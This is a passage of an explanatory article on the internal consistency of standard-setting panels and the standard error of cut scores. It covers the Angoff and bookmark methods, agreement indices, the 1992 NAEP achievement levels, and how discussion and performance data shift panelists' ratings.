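# Internal consistency of standard-setting panels and the standard error of a cut score

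## What a cut score is and what it means for one to be uncertain

A cut score is the point on a test scale that separates two categories, such as pass and fail. Medical boards use cut scores to decide who may practise, and some school systems use them to decide who graduates. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a United States survey of what schoolchildren know, uses three to sort students into Below Basic, Basic, Proficient and Advanced. A panel of experts usually works out these points through a structured process called standard setting, because nothing in the test itself fixes them. As Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004) point out in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, the panel only recommends a number, which a board or agency with the authority to set the cut score then adopts, adjusts or rejects.

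A cut score comes from people's judgments, so another panel, or the same panel on another day, might have set a different one. Researchers who study the internal consistency of standard setting try to measure how different it might have been. The same question arises for AI. Some developers and regulators set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI capability at which they require stronger safeguards, and these thresholds are based largely on expert judgment. If a second group of equally qualified experts would have set a different threshold, the safeguards depend partly on who was on the panel.

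### How a panel arrives at a number

The most widely studied item-by-item procedure is the Angoff method, from a 1971 chapter by the psychometrician William Angoff. Each panelist imagines a borderline examinee, a test-taker who only just belongs in the higher category. Angoff mainly proposed deciding whether this person could answer each item, then counting the items they would get right. In a footnote, he offered a variation in which panelists instead estimate the probability of a correct answer. Cizek, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores* (1996), reports that this variation has dominated practice. Many panelists find it easier to picture 100 borderline examinees and estimate how many would answer correctly.

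Suppose that three panelists judge an invented test of five items:

| Item | Panelist A | Panelist B | Panelist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 3.40 | 2.60 | 3.30 |

Each column adds up to the score that the panelist expects of a borderline examinee. The cut score is the average of the three sums: (3.40 + 2.60 + 3.30) / 3 = 3.10 items out of five, or 62 percent. Nobody can score 3.10, so the cut score has to be rounded. Cizek advises rounding up, which makes the pass mark four correct answers.

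If a different expert, whose estimates sum to 2.70, took Panelist C's seat, the average would fall to 2.90 and the pass mark to three. A real test has more items and a real panel has more members, so each person has less influence, but replacing a panelist can still change the cut score in the same way. Making the estimates is also a lot of work. With 100 items and three cut scores, each panelist makes 300 judgments in every pass, according to the National Academies' *Reliability of the Achievement Levels* (2017), an evaluation of how NAEP set its levels in 1992.

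The bookmark method, which dates from 1996, asks for fewer judgments. Panelists receive a booklet with the items in order of difficulty, easiest first, and place a marker where they think a borderline examinee's chance of success first drops below some agreed value, usually 0.67. The cut score is not the number of items before the marker. Analysts use a statistical model of the test to find the ability level at which an examinee has a 0.67 chance of success at that place in the booklet, and then convert that ability into a test score. In the simplest such model, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the examinee's ability θ and the item's difficulty δ:

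P(correct) = exp(θ − δ) / (1 + exp(θ − δ))

Setting P to 0.67 gives θ = δ + 0.708, and setting it to 0.50 gives θ = δ. Cizek and colleagues cite research in favour of each value. The organisers set P before any panelist opens the booklet, and a marker in the same place gives a different cut score depending on the value they choose.

Both methods normally run over several rounds of judgments. The NAEP exercise had three rounds. Between rounds, the organisers show panelists how their own cut scores compare with everyone else's, and often what share of real examinees would fall into each category. The panelists discuss the differences and then revise their estimates separately. Hambleton's *Setting Performance Standards on Educational Assessments and Criteria for Evaluating the Process* includes the same process in an eleven-step outline and adds data on how hard each item was for actual examinees.

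Cizek gives an example with 13 panelists, ten items and two rounds. The panelists' individual cut scores ranged from 57 to 82 percent correct in the first round and from 63 to 79 in the second. The panel's average rose only from 72.6 to 73.8. It is unclear whether the narrower spread makes 73.8 more dependable than 72.6, because by the second round the panelists were no longer judging independently.

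### The standard error of a cut score

The measurement theorist Robert Brennan posed the central question in 1995: "how variable would the cut scores be if the process were replicated?" The standard error of the cut score measures this variability. It is the standard deviation of the final cut scores that would result if the whole exercise, including recruitment, training and every round of judgment, were repeated many times. If those scores follow a normal curve, about two thirds of them fall within one standard error of their average and about 95 percent within two.

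Brennan treats all the rounds together as a single replication of the whole exercise, because a second round starts from the results of the first instead of repeating it.

The definition also doesn't specify what may change between repetitions. The National Academies describe the usual case as a repeat with the same panelists, items and method, and then add variants in which one or more of these differ. Each variant has its own standard error. A repeat with the same panelists can show how stable their judgments are, but not whether other people would agree with them. Hambleton sets a more demanding test, asking whether a second sample of panelists with the same characteristics as the first would produce similar standards. He considers the validity of the result much reduced if nobody can show that it would. The 1999 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the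 American profession's code of practice, likewise calls for a panel large and representative enough that a replication would not give greatly different results.

Testing programs seldom repeat a full standard-setting exercise, so they estimate the standard error from the spread of judgments within one panel, using formulas that assume panelists are drawn at random and judge independently, or from the difference between two panels' cut scores. The estimate can affect the final cut score. In 1992 the board that governs NAEP lowered its panels' recommended mathematics cut scores by one standard error and accepted the reading cut scores unchanged.

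Test reports give the similarly named standard error of measurement more often than the standard error of the cut score. The standard error of measurement is the uncertainty in one test-taker's score, or how much that score would vary across equivalent versions of the test. In an invented licensing test of 100 items, the cut score is 70 and candidates average 75 with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of measurement is 3 points and the standard error of the cut score is 2.

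A candidate who scored 71 could easily score 68 on another version, and fail. But a second sitting would turn about as many fails into passes as passes into fails, so the pass rate would stay near 69 percent if scores follow a normal curve. An error in the cut score, however, makes the test easier or harder to pass for everyone. If the panel had set the cut score one standard error lower, at 68, about 76 percent of the candidates would have passed, compared with about 62 percent at 72. Testing each candidate twice and averaging the results would reduce the standard error of measurement but not the standard error of the cut score.

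### Where consistency fits among the evidence for a cut score

Michael Kane, a theorist of test validity, divided the evidence for a cut score into procedural, internal and external.

Procedural evidence concerns how the exercise was conducted, including who sat on the panel, what training they had, and whether they understood the task and had enough time for it. Hambleton recounts that the organisers of the first attempt to set NAEP standards misjudged how long the steps would take and had to recall 60 panelists from around the country for a second meeting. External evidence comes from outside the exercise, for instance from a different standard-setting method or an independent sign of who is competent. Evaluators of the 1992 NAEP levels gathered external evidence by comparing teachers' ratings of their students with the levels the test assigned.

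Internal evidence comes from the judgments themselves and concerns their consistency. In a 2006 handbook chapter that the National Academies follow, Ronald Hambleton and Mary Pitoniak split it into three kinds. The five-item example can illustrate each.

- **Agreement between panelists.** Panelists A, B and C arrived at 3.40, 2.60 and 3.30. The standard deviation of these sums, about 0.44 items, is the usual measure of how far they disagree.
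- **Consistency within a panelist.** All three gave Item 5 the lowest probability. If real examinees find Item 5 easy, the panelists have misread it, and a cut score from a test with more such items would come out differently. Analysts also check whether a panelist's implied standard changes with the format or difficulty of the items.
- **Consistency across replications.** Three other experts repeat the exercise, and the analyst compares their cut score with 3.10.

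Only the last of these directly measures what the standard error describes. Agreement within one panel is indirect evidence and can mislead, because panelists who have talked for two days may agree closely on a number that another panel would not have chosen after as much discussion.

Even perfect consistency would not show that a cut score is right. Kane argued in a 2001 chapter that consistent results are not compelling evidence for the proposed interpretation of a cut score, though consistency "does rule out one challenge to validity." If repeating the procedure gives widely different cut scores, nobody has good grounds for defending any one of them. Similar results remove that objection but leave the others. For example, three panelists who all overestimate what a newly qualified nurse knows will agree on a cut score that fails competent nurses, and the next three may do the same.

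### Whether there is a true cut score to be uncertain about

The word "error" suggests that a cut score has a correct value, which the panel missed. The measurement specialist Richard Jaeger argued in 1989 that no right answer exists, except perhaps in the minds of the judges. He said that much early research had treated standard setting like estimating an unknown population quantity. Gene Glass had gone further in 1978, arguing that every attempt to set standards was either arbitrary or derived from arbitrary premises. Glass's opponents replied that a standard can rest on judgment without being capricious.

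Cizek therefore defined standard setting without reference to a true cut score, as properly following a rational system of rules that produces a number. The definition is modeled on due process in law, where a fair procedure makes the outcome legitimate. By 2004 Cizek and colleagues were calling it a widely accepted tenet that panels do not search for a knowable boundary between existing categories. Panels instead create the categories by translating a policy into a point on a scale. A 2020 paper on clinical examinations, *Standard setting made easy*, adds that because no cut score has a gold standard, comparing the results of two methods cannot establish that either is valid.

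On some views, a cut score can still be correct in a limited sense. Kane distinguishes the performance standard, the level of competence people have in mind, from the passing score that expresses it on the scale. A passing score can then express a standard well or badly, even if nothing outside human purposes makes the standard itself true. Mark Reckase assumes in his theory of standard setting that every panelist has an intended cut score, so one can ask whether a method recovers it.

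If the objection is sound, it might seem to undercut the standard error as well, since there would be nothing to be in error about. It does not, because the definition never mentions a true value. One can ask how far damages awards would vary if ten juries heard the same case, without supposing that the case has a true award. Write X for the cut score from one repetition and μ for the average over all repetitions. The standard error is the typical distance of X from μ, and μ is only the point around which panels scatter. Someone who does believe in a true cut score τ needs one more term:

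average of (X − τ)² = (standard error)² + (μ − τ)²

The last term is the bias shared by all repetitions. Someone who denies that τ exists can drop this term, but anyone who accepts τ needs external evidence to look for the bias, because repeating the same procedure does not change it.

The older Nedelsky method shows how such a bias might arise. Panelists cross out the wrong options that a borderline examinee would recognise as wrong, and the method treats the examinee as guessing among the rest. An item with two options left gets a probability of 0.50 and an item with one left gets 1.00, with no values possible in between. Panelists are reluctant to assign 1.00, and Lorrie Shepard suggested that this is why the method often gives lower cut scores than other methods. Many Nedelsky panels could therefore agree closely on a cut score that every Angoff panel would find too low. The standard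 error across repetitions of the Nedelsky method would be small, but it would be much larger if it also included variation from the choice of method.

A cut score's distance from τ can be measured only when researchers set τ themselves. *Insights into the Angoff method*, a 2016 simulation study, simulates panelists with chosen attributes and compares their panels' cut scores with a "true" one fixed in advance. With human panels, researchers can observe only the scatter.

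## Agreement between panelists and consistency within each panelist

The 1992 NAEP exercise produced much evidence on agreement between panelists and consistency within each panelist. Its results set off a long argument about whether panelists can make the judgments the Angoff method requires.

### Indices of agreement

The standard deviation of the panelists' cut scores is the simplest index of agreement between them, and the easiest to interpret because it is in the units of the test. No agreed value separates good agreement from bad. According to the National Academies, analysts look at whether the standard deviation falls from round to round and how large it is after the final round.

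The intraclass correlation uses the item ratings behind the cut scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat every measurement as a sum of parts. In standard setting, the rating that panelist j gives to item i would be

x_ij = μ + r_i + c_j + v_ij

Here μ is the average of all ratings, r_i is how much easier than average the panel finds the item, c_j is how far panelist j's ratings run above or below everyone else's, and v_ij is whatever remains. Each part has a variance, written σ² with a matching subscript. The coefficient comes in two versions:

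consistency = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_v²)

absolute agreement = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_c² + σ_v²)

The consistency version leaves out σ_c², the variance that arises when some panelists give higher ratings than others across the board. That does no harm if the aim is only to rank the items. But a panelist's cut score is the sum of that panelist's ratings, so c_j goes straight into it. Three invented panelists show how much the omission can hide:

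| Item | Panelist D | Panelist E | Panelist F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 3.70 | 2.80 | 1.90 |

All three panelists rank the items in the same order, with nearly the same differences between them. The estimated variances are 0.0284 for items, 0.0323 for panelists and 0.0005 for the remainder. The consistency correlation is therefore 0.98, which on its own would make the panel look almost unanimous, but absolute agreement is only 0.46. The panelists' cut scores run from 38 to 74 percent of the marks, with a standard deviation of 0.90 items.

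*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a psychology paper, makes the same distinction. Researchers who want to select faces rated above a preset score need absolute agreement, which Cronbach's alpha, a widely used reliability coefficient, does not measure.

Studies also differ in whether they report the coefficient for one panelist or for the panel's average. The version for the average divides σ_c² and σ_v² by the number of panelists, which raises absolute agreement in the example from 0.46 to 0.72 with the same ratings. George, Haque and Oyebode (2006), in *Standard setting*, reported a coefficient of 0.82 for seven clinicians who rated 50 psychiatry questions, and called it very good. That coefficient is for the average of the seven, and the corresponding coefficient for a single clinician is about 0.39.

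Even the absolute-agreement version is an imperfect guide to the cut score, because it rises with σ_r². A test that mixes very easy and very hard items will give a higher coefficient than one whose items are all alike, however much the panelists' totals differ. In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* (Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues, 2025), two panels of six rated the same 20 multiple-choice questions. The panel with the higher coefficient (0.87 against 0.80) had more widely spread cut scores, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points against 1.9. Both coefficients count as good on the scale the study used, although the two panels' cut scores were about 16 points apart.

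Kappa is for panelists who sort items or examinees into categories instead of giving numbers. It compares the observed rate of agreement, p_o, with the rate that chance alone would produce, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two panelists use Angoff's original yes-or-no version on ten items. Each answers yes to eight items, and they give the same answer on eight of the ten. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the items by chance, so κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. This κ is low even though both panelists have the same cut score of eight.

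Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. Yousefi Afrashteh (2021), in *Comparison of the validity of bookmark and Angoff standard setting methods*, used both forms to measure classification agreement in two groups of 12 laboratory specialists. Ho and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa with the Ebel method, in which panelists sort each item by difficulty and by relevance. Their panelists were dental specialists who taught the course, but they agreed little on which questions were hard. Kappa for difficulty was 0.26 and 0.19 on multiple-choice questions, and only 0.03 for one of the panels on short-answer questions, which is hardly better than chance.

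### The 1992 NAEP exercise

ACT, the testing company that ran the exercise for NAEP's governing board, had to produce 18 cut scores: three levels in each of three grades, for both mathematics and reading. Panelists gave Angoff probabilities for items that markers scored as right or wrong. For extended-response questions, which earned up to four points on a scale, they instead picked out real student answers that looked typical of the borderline. Evaluators from the National Academy of Education, a different body from the National Academies, then converted the results to NAEP's reporting scale. The standard deviations of the panelists' cut scores on that scale were as follows:

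| Grade and level | Maths, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Reading, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Basic | 21.0 | 21.8 | 18.5 | 19.6 | 12.9 | 9.4 |
| 4 Proficient | 16.9 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 13.9 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| 4 Advanced | 18.3 | 15.9 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| 8 Basic | 28.8 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.5 | 14.7 | 17.1 |
| 8 Proficient | 20.7 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 13.8 | 15.1 |
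| 8 Advanced | 19.5 | 15.9 | 17.0 | 13.9 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| 12 Basic | 25.7 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 12 Proficient | 14.0 | 14.1 | 13.9 | 9.3 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| 12 Advanced | 11.6 | 12.4 | 12.7 | 24.2 | 11.5 | 16.3 |

Students within one grade have a standard deviation of about 40 points. In the last round, the standard deviation of panelists' cut scores was still 32 to 46 percent of that figure in mathematics and 18 to 43 percent in reading. The evaluators noted that if panelists' cut scores have a standard deviation of 14 points, the middle two thirds of panelists span 28 points, roughly the distance between students at the 25th and 50th percentiles. The National Academies' chapter on reliability gives no panel sizes, so these figures alone are not enough to calculate a standard error for the panel's average.

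Organisers expect panelists to move closer together as they see one another's results and discuss them. In mathematics they did so for eight of the nine cut scores, though often only slightly. In reading they did so for only five. Six of the nine reading standard deviations rose between the second and third rounds, partly reversing any agreement the first discussion had produced. Most panel averages moved by a few points, but the fourth-grade Advanced averages fell by 9.5 points in mathematics and 14 in reading.

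The evaluators found larger discrepancies when they worked out cut scores from one type of item at a time. NAEP's scale already allows for how hard each item is, so panelists who held a single standard in mind would arrive at about the same cut score from easy items as from hard ones. In all 18 cases the hard items gave a higher cut score, by 16 to 38 points. The Proficient cut score for twelfth-grade mathematics shows how much the choice of items mattered:

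| Items used | Cut score | Students at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves of the item pool, averaged | 334 | 16% |
| Easy items | 306.8 | 42% |
| Hard items | 338.3 | 12% |
| Multiple-choice | 324.3 | 24% |
| Short-answer | 343.6 | 9% |
| All items scored right or wrong | 333.9 | 16% |
| Extended-response | 374.0 | 1% |

Panelists tend to underestimate how well examinees do on easy items and overestimate how well they do on hard ones, so their ratings of easy items imply a lower borderline ability than their ratings of hard items. In the Rasch model, for example, a borderline examinee with an ability of 0 has a 0.73 chance of answering an item of difficulty −1 correctly and a 0.27 chance on an item of difficulty 1. A panelist who rates these items 0.65 and 0.35 puts them in the right order but understates the difference between them. The rating of the easy item then implies a borderline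 ability of −0.38, and the rating of the hard item implies +0.38.

The gap between formats is less well explained. Extended-response questions always gave a higher cut score than right-or-wrong items. In fourth-grade mathematics, 61 percent of students would have reached Basic if the cut score had been based on the right-or-wrong items alone, and 6 percent if it had been based on the extended-response questions alone. Panelists used a different method for each of these formats, so either the format or the method might be responsible. They used the Angoff method for both multiple-choice and short-answer items, and the differences between those cut scores were smaller but did not disappear. They ranged from 0.2 points for fourth-grade Proficient mathematics (246.7 and 246.9) to 55 points for eighth-grade Basic reading. ACT considered several causes, including higher expectations for written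 answers, poor training and an unlucky choice of sample papers, but concluded that it could not tell from its data which was responsible. In 2017 the National Academies reported that there was still no definitive explanation.

The ratings looked better in ACT's own check. ACT assigned each of 619 mathematics items to the lowest level at which the panel's average rating passed 0.65, then tested whether students at that level's cut score had at least a 0.65 chance of success. They did for 514 items, or 83 percent. The match was 97 percent at Basic and 72 percent at Advanced, and the overall correlation between ratings and actual probabilities was 0.88. But this correlation, like the consistency coefficient, can be high even when the ratings are too close to the middle of the scale. Such ratings can correlate almost perfectly with the true probabilities and still imply different standards on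 easy and hard items. ACT also found no significant differences when it varied the order of the items or compared different sets of items.

It had also built a replication into the design. Each panelist belonged to Group A or Group B, and the groups followed identical procedures on separate halves of the item pool, which ACT had made as equivalent as it could. Half the difference between the two groups' cut scores is the standard error of their average:

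| Grade and subject | Basic | Proficient | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Mathematics | 211 (1.87) | 248 (4.06) | 280 (3.98) |
| 4 Reading | 212 (2.48) | 243 (2.06) | 275 (8.76) |
| 8 Mathematics | 256 (2.40) | 294 (5.72) | 331 (4.84) |
| 8 Reading | 244 (2.59) | 283 (0.84) | 328 (7.75) |
| 12 Mathematics | 287 (4.18) | 334 (0.25) | 366 (0.72) |
| 12 Reading | 269 (7.93) | 304 (2.81) | 348 (4.11) |

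The standard errors, in brackets, average 3.1 points in mathematics and 4.4 in reading, or 8 and 9 percent of the spread among students that ACT used for each subject. The distance between the two groups is twice the standard error and ranged from 0.5 to 17.5 points. The National Academies add and subtract two standard errors to get 95 percent intervals, such as 257 to 293 for fourth-grade Advanced reading, but warn that two replications are too few for a stable estimate. The warning is justified because, if cut scores follow a normal curve, an interval built this way from only two groups will contain the long-run average about 70 percent of the time.

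The groups agreed most closely on the Proficient cut score for twelfth-grade mathematics, where they differed by half a point. Yet that cut score differed by 31 points between easy and hard items and by 40 between right-or-wrong and extended-response items. Both groups rated a similar mix of items, so whatever habits they shared affected both groups alike and were not reflected in the standard error.

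Shepard, Glaser and colleagues (1993) concluded in their evaluation, *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement*, that NAEP's achievement levels were unreasonably high. They recommended that the board drop the Angoff method and stop reporting the 1992 results by achievement level. Tavakol, O'Brien and Stewart (2023), in *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, quote the evaluation as calling the procedure fundamentally flawed because it "depends on cognitive judgments that are virtually impossible to make". The National Research Council's *Setting Reasonable and Useful Performance Standards* (1999) also called the way NAEP set its levels "fundamentally flawed" and recommended replacing it.

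The governing board went ahead anyway and reported results by achievement level in 1993. It handled the gap between formats with a weighted average, which gave a single number but did not establish which format was right. In fourth-grade reading, 78 percent of students would have reached Basic on the right-or-wrong items alone, compared with 59 percent at the recommended cut score. Two defenders of the Angoff method, Loomis and Bourque, later argued that no alternative seemed as easy to use, as technically sound or as well researched. Their argument supports keeping the method but does not address the criticism that panelists cannot make the judgments it requires.

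### Comparing a panelist's ratings with a single ability level

The charge concerns individual panelists, and a method for examining them one at a time already existed. Van der Linden (1981), in *A latent trait method for determining inconsistencies*, pointed out that an Angoff panelist's ratings ought to fit together. If they all describe the same borderline examinee, there should be one ability level that accounts for every one of them. The analysis runs as follows:

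1. Fit a statistical model of the test to real examinees' answers, which gives the chance of success on each item at every ability level.
2. Add up one panelist's ratings and find the ability level at which the model predicts that total. This is the borderline that the panelist's cut score implies.
3. Read off each item's chance of success at that ability level.
4. Subtract these probabilities from the panelist's ratings, ignore the signs, and average the differences. The result is the panelist's error, E.

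An index of consistency puts E on a scale from 0 to 1:

C = 1 − E / M

where M is the average error the panelist would make by getting every item as wrong as possible. If the model gives an item a 0.30 chance, for example, the worst possible rating is 1.00, which is off by 0.70.

Van der Linden (1982), in *Assessing Inconsistencies in Standard Setting with the Angoff or Nedelsky Technique*, examined panelists' consistency on a 25-item physics test taken by 156 tenth-grade pupils. Eighteen items fitted the Rasch model well enough to use. Eight panelists had applied the Angoff method and nine the Nedelsky method. Both groups made serious errors, often giving an easy item a low probability of a correct answer and a hard item a high one. The Nedelsky errors were considerably larger, as one might expect from a method that allows only a few probability values.

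Tavakol and colleagues applied the method to two 90-item tests for final-year medical students at the University of Nottingham. Eight members of the clinical faculty gave the ratings, without seeing any data on how students had done. The answers of 358 students supplied the item probabilities, through a model that extends the Rasch model by letting items differ in how sharply they separate strong students from weak ones and in how easy they are to guess:

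P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker students, and c is the chance that a very weak student guesses the answer. The panelists' errors ranged from 0.10 to 0.16, and the consistency index C ranged from 0.74 to 0.83. The correlation between the panel's average rating for each item and the model's probability was 0.83 on one test and 0.84 on the other. Tavakol and colleagues judged the errors not serious and smaller than those van der Linden had found.

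An error of 0.14 is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the error of a panelist who doesn't look at the items at all. Tavakol and colleagues print their most consistent panelist's ratings of 20 items from the first test. Those ratings are off by an average of 0.15, but rating every item 0.60 would have been off by only 0.10. The panelist rated one of the 20 items 0.75 when the model's value was 0.36. The panelist's error over the full test was lower, at 0.12, but a value of C near 0.8 evidently does not require much skill at telling hard items from easy ones.

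Other studies have also found that panelists judge single items with only moderate consistency and accuracy. When three of the clinicians in the study by George and colleagues rated the same questions again six months later, their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.59 to 0.74. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (2026), faculty members' estimates correlated with observed item difficulty at only 0.44, and estimates from a panel of language models at 0.55.

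The bookmark method does not require panelists to make these estimates, because the items are already sorted by difficulty. Panelists must still keep one borderline examinee in mind, and changing the booklet can test whether they do. *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments* (Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues, 2017) varied the difficulty of the booklets. A panelist with a harder booklet should reach the same cut score by placing the marker nearer the front, where the items are as hard as those further back in an easier booklet. Instead, the cut scores differed systematically and substantially with the difficulty of the booklet. The experiment does not show what the panelists were doing, but the result would be consistent with some of them favouring a certain part of the booklet whatever it contained. Clauser and colleagues remarked that researchers had rarely published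 evidence of this kind on the bookmark method, despite its wide use.

*The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting* (Baldwin, Margolis and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study, varied the question put to content experts instead of the booklet. It randomly assigned them to look for the place where the borderline examinee's chance of success falls below either 0.67 or 0.80. In the Rasch model, an examinee needs 0.68 units more ability to have a 0.80 chance of success on an item than to have a 0.67 chance. Experts working with 0.80 should therefore have stopped at an item 0.68 units easier, which would have made the two groups' cut scores agree, but the cut scores differed substantially.

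### Whether individual errors cancel

Kane held that internally inconsistent results "do not justify any conclusions". By that standard, the ratings from NAEP and Nottingham would not support a cut score, whatever their average. The counterargument is that a cut score averages ratings over every item and panelist, so an estimate that is too high on one item may offset one that is too low on another.

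The reply is strong when the errors are random, because ratings that look poor item by item could still produce a steady cut score. An average error of 0.14 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.18 for each rating, if errors follow a normal curve. Over 90 items, independent errors of that size would typically move one panelist's total by about 1.7 items. Averaging the totals of eight such panelists would reduce this to about 0.6 items, which is less than one percent of the test.

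*A Comprehensive Item Response Theory Framework for Evaluating Standard Setting* (Wyse, 2009) used data from a 2005 NAEP pilot study to estimate how far inconsistent judgments might have moved cut scores from the ones panelists intended. The effect on the percentage of students above the cut score could be large for a single panelist but was mostly small for a whole panel, except at the Basic level under the Angoff method and at Basic and Proficient under a variant of the bookmark method. In the 2026 comparison of ten faculty members with five language models, both panels' judgments tracked item difficulty only moderately, but their cut scores were close enough to pass and fail exactly the same students.

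Van der Linden's method alone cannot show whether a panelist's cut score is sound. It takes the implied ability level from the panelist's own total, so the positive and negative differences always add up to zero. A panelist with an E of zero could still set a cut score that everyone else thinks absurd, and one with a large E could have a total that matches the intended standard exactly. The effect of the errors on the cut score depends on whether they follow a pattern and whether panelists share it.

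The NAEP results suggest that they do. In the example of one easy and one hard item, pulling the ratings towards the middle leaves the cut score correct, since 0.65 and 0.35 add up to the correct total of 1.00. With a second hard item, the ratings add up to 1.35 instead of the correct 1.27, so the cut score is too high. A second easy item instead would make it too low. The errors therefore cancel only if the test has a suitable balance of easy and hard items, and adding panelists with the same habit does not change that balance.

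The Nottingham ratings also suggest that panelists share errors. Tavakol and colleagues print the ratings of 20 items from the first test by two panelists, one of the most consistent and one of the least. Both erred in the same direction on 17 of the 20 items, and their errors correlate at about 0.92. The model may account for part of this correlation, because a mistake in an item's estimated difficulty would affect both panelists' errors, and 358 students is not a large sample for estimating three quantities per item. If most of the error is common to the panel, averaging over eight people removes little of it, and the uncertainty stays closer to 1.7 items than to 0.6. That is under two percent of a 90-item test, but it would be a larger share of a short one.

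The reply is weakest for the bookmark method, where each panelist places one marker per cut score and so has no item-by-item errors to average out. A hard booklet also shifts the whole group's cut scores in one direction. A larger panel using the same booklet would make the average more precise but would not remove that shift.

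## What changes between rounds of judgment

A panelist who misjudges an item in the first round can correct the mistake in the second, after talking to colleagues and seeing how real examinees performed. Final ratings are usually closer together than first ones. Testing programs often treat this convergence as a sign that the cut score has become more dependable, although it can also happen because panelists defer to a colleague or copy the performance data.

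### Colleagues' ratings, discussion and performance data

Three things can move panelists between rounds: their colleagues' ratings, discussion, and data on how examinees performed.

Seeing colleagues' ratings mainly affects the spread. In the five-item example, Panelists A, B and C had an average of 3.10 and a standard deviation of 0.44. If each moves halfway to the average, the standard deviation halves and the cut score stays at 3.10. If only Panelist B moves, from 2.60 to 3.10, the standard deviation falls to 0.15 and the cut score rises to 3.27.

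Discussion can move every panelist's estimate at once. If one panelist points out that a supposedly wrong answer to an item is defensible, all three might lower their estimates. In her 1989 review of social influence in standard setting, Anne Fitzpatrick raised a less welcome possibility, group polarization, in which discussion pushes a group's average further in the direction it already leaned. Psychologists' two main explanations are that members hear mostly arguments for the side the group already favors, and that they compare themselves with one another and shift towards the position the group seems to value. Panelists learn something about the items from the arguments, even one-sided ones, but not from comparing themselves with others.

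Panelists may see performance data showing what percentage of all examinees answered an item correctly, how this varied between strong and weak examinees, or how many chose each wrong answer. Some programs instead calculate a conditional p-value, which is the chance that an examinee exactly at the current cut score answers the item correctly. In the Rasch model, this is the probability of a correct answer when θ is set at the current cut score. The conditional p-values for a whole test therefore add up to the current cut score, and a panelist who copied them all would be voting to keep it. Peabody (2014), in *Effects of Item-Level Feedback on the Ratings Provided by Judges*, calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mee, Clauser and Margolis (2013), in *The Impact of Process Instructions on Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data*, warn that panelists who see performance data may stop judging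 the test's content and instead compare examinees with one another.

All the panelists see the same data, which tends to narrow the spread of their cut scores and move the average towards the cut score the data imply.

In a 2003 meta-analysis of changes to the Angoff method, Hurtz and Auerbach found that discussion tended to raise cut scores and bring panelists' estimates closer together, while data on examinees' performance tended to lower cut scores. Panelists who used a common definition of the borderline examinee agreed more closely. Those who also discussed their estimates set the highest cut scores on average and agreed most closely.

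Polarization would explain the rise after discussion if panels initially leaned towards strictness, but so would strict panelists having better arguments or more seniority. Whatever the reason, adding a discussion or a table of data may shift the cut score in a predictable direction, and repeating the exercise would not reveal the shift.

### What panelists do with performance data

Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges’ Cut Scores*, compared the ratings of 18 independent panels before and after they saw performance data for three medical licensing examinations. The cut score changed significantly on every panel, and on most panels the change had a nontrivial effect on the failure rate. The spread among panelists generally narrowed. Peabody notes that these results do not support the idea that performance data usually lower cut scores.

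An earlier dissertation on the 18 panels, *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores* (Margolis, 2011), treated the convergence as evidence for the validity of the procedure. Margolis also argued that panelists were not simply following the data, because the cut scores did not change systematically. That doesn't follow, because copying the data would lower the cut scores of panels that started above the cut score implied by the data and raise those of panels that started below it.

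Giving panelists wrong data is a more direct test. Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009) did this in two studies for a medical licensing examination, reported in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*. Peabody describes how they altered the data. In the first study, they raised or lowered the conditional p-values of about half the items by 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 standard deviations and built the performance data from the altered values. These changes turned out to be fairly small. In the second study, they replaced the data for half the items with data for other items.

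Panelists in both studies changed their ratings substantially whether the data were accurate or altered. If they had weighed the data against their own knowledge of the subject, they should have changed their ratings less when the data were altered.

Mee and colleagues repeated the manipulation with three panels, but told the panelists that some of the data were wrong without saying which. These panelists used the data less than those in the parallel studies did. The accuracy of the data still made little difference to how much they changed their judgments, so the warning seems to have made them more sceptical of the data in general but no better at spotting the false figures.

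Peabody's own evidence came from a mistake in an operational exercise in which 46 board-certified physicians, each working alone, rated 120 items online. For each item they answered the question, estimated how many borderline candidates would get it right, saw the correct answer and the conditional p-value, and then gave a final rating. The organisers had accidentally reversed the conditional p-values, so for the first item the physicians saw 7 percent instead of the true value of 93 percent.

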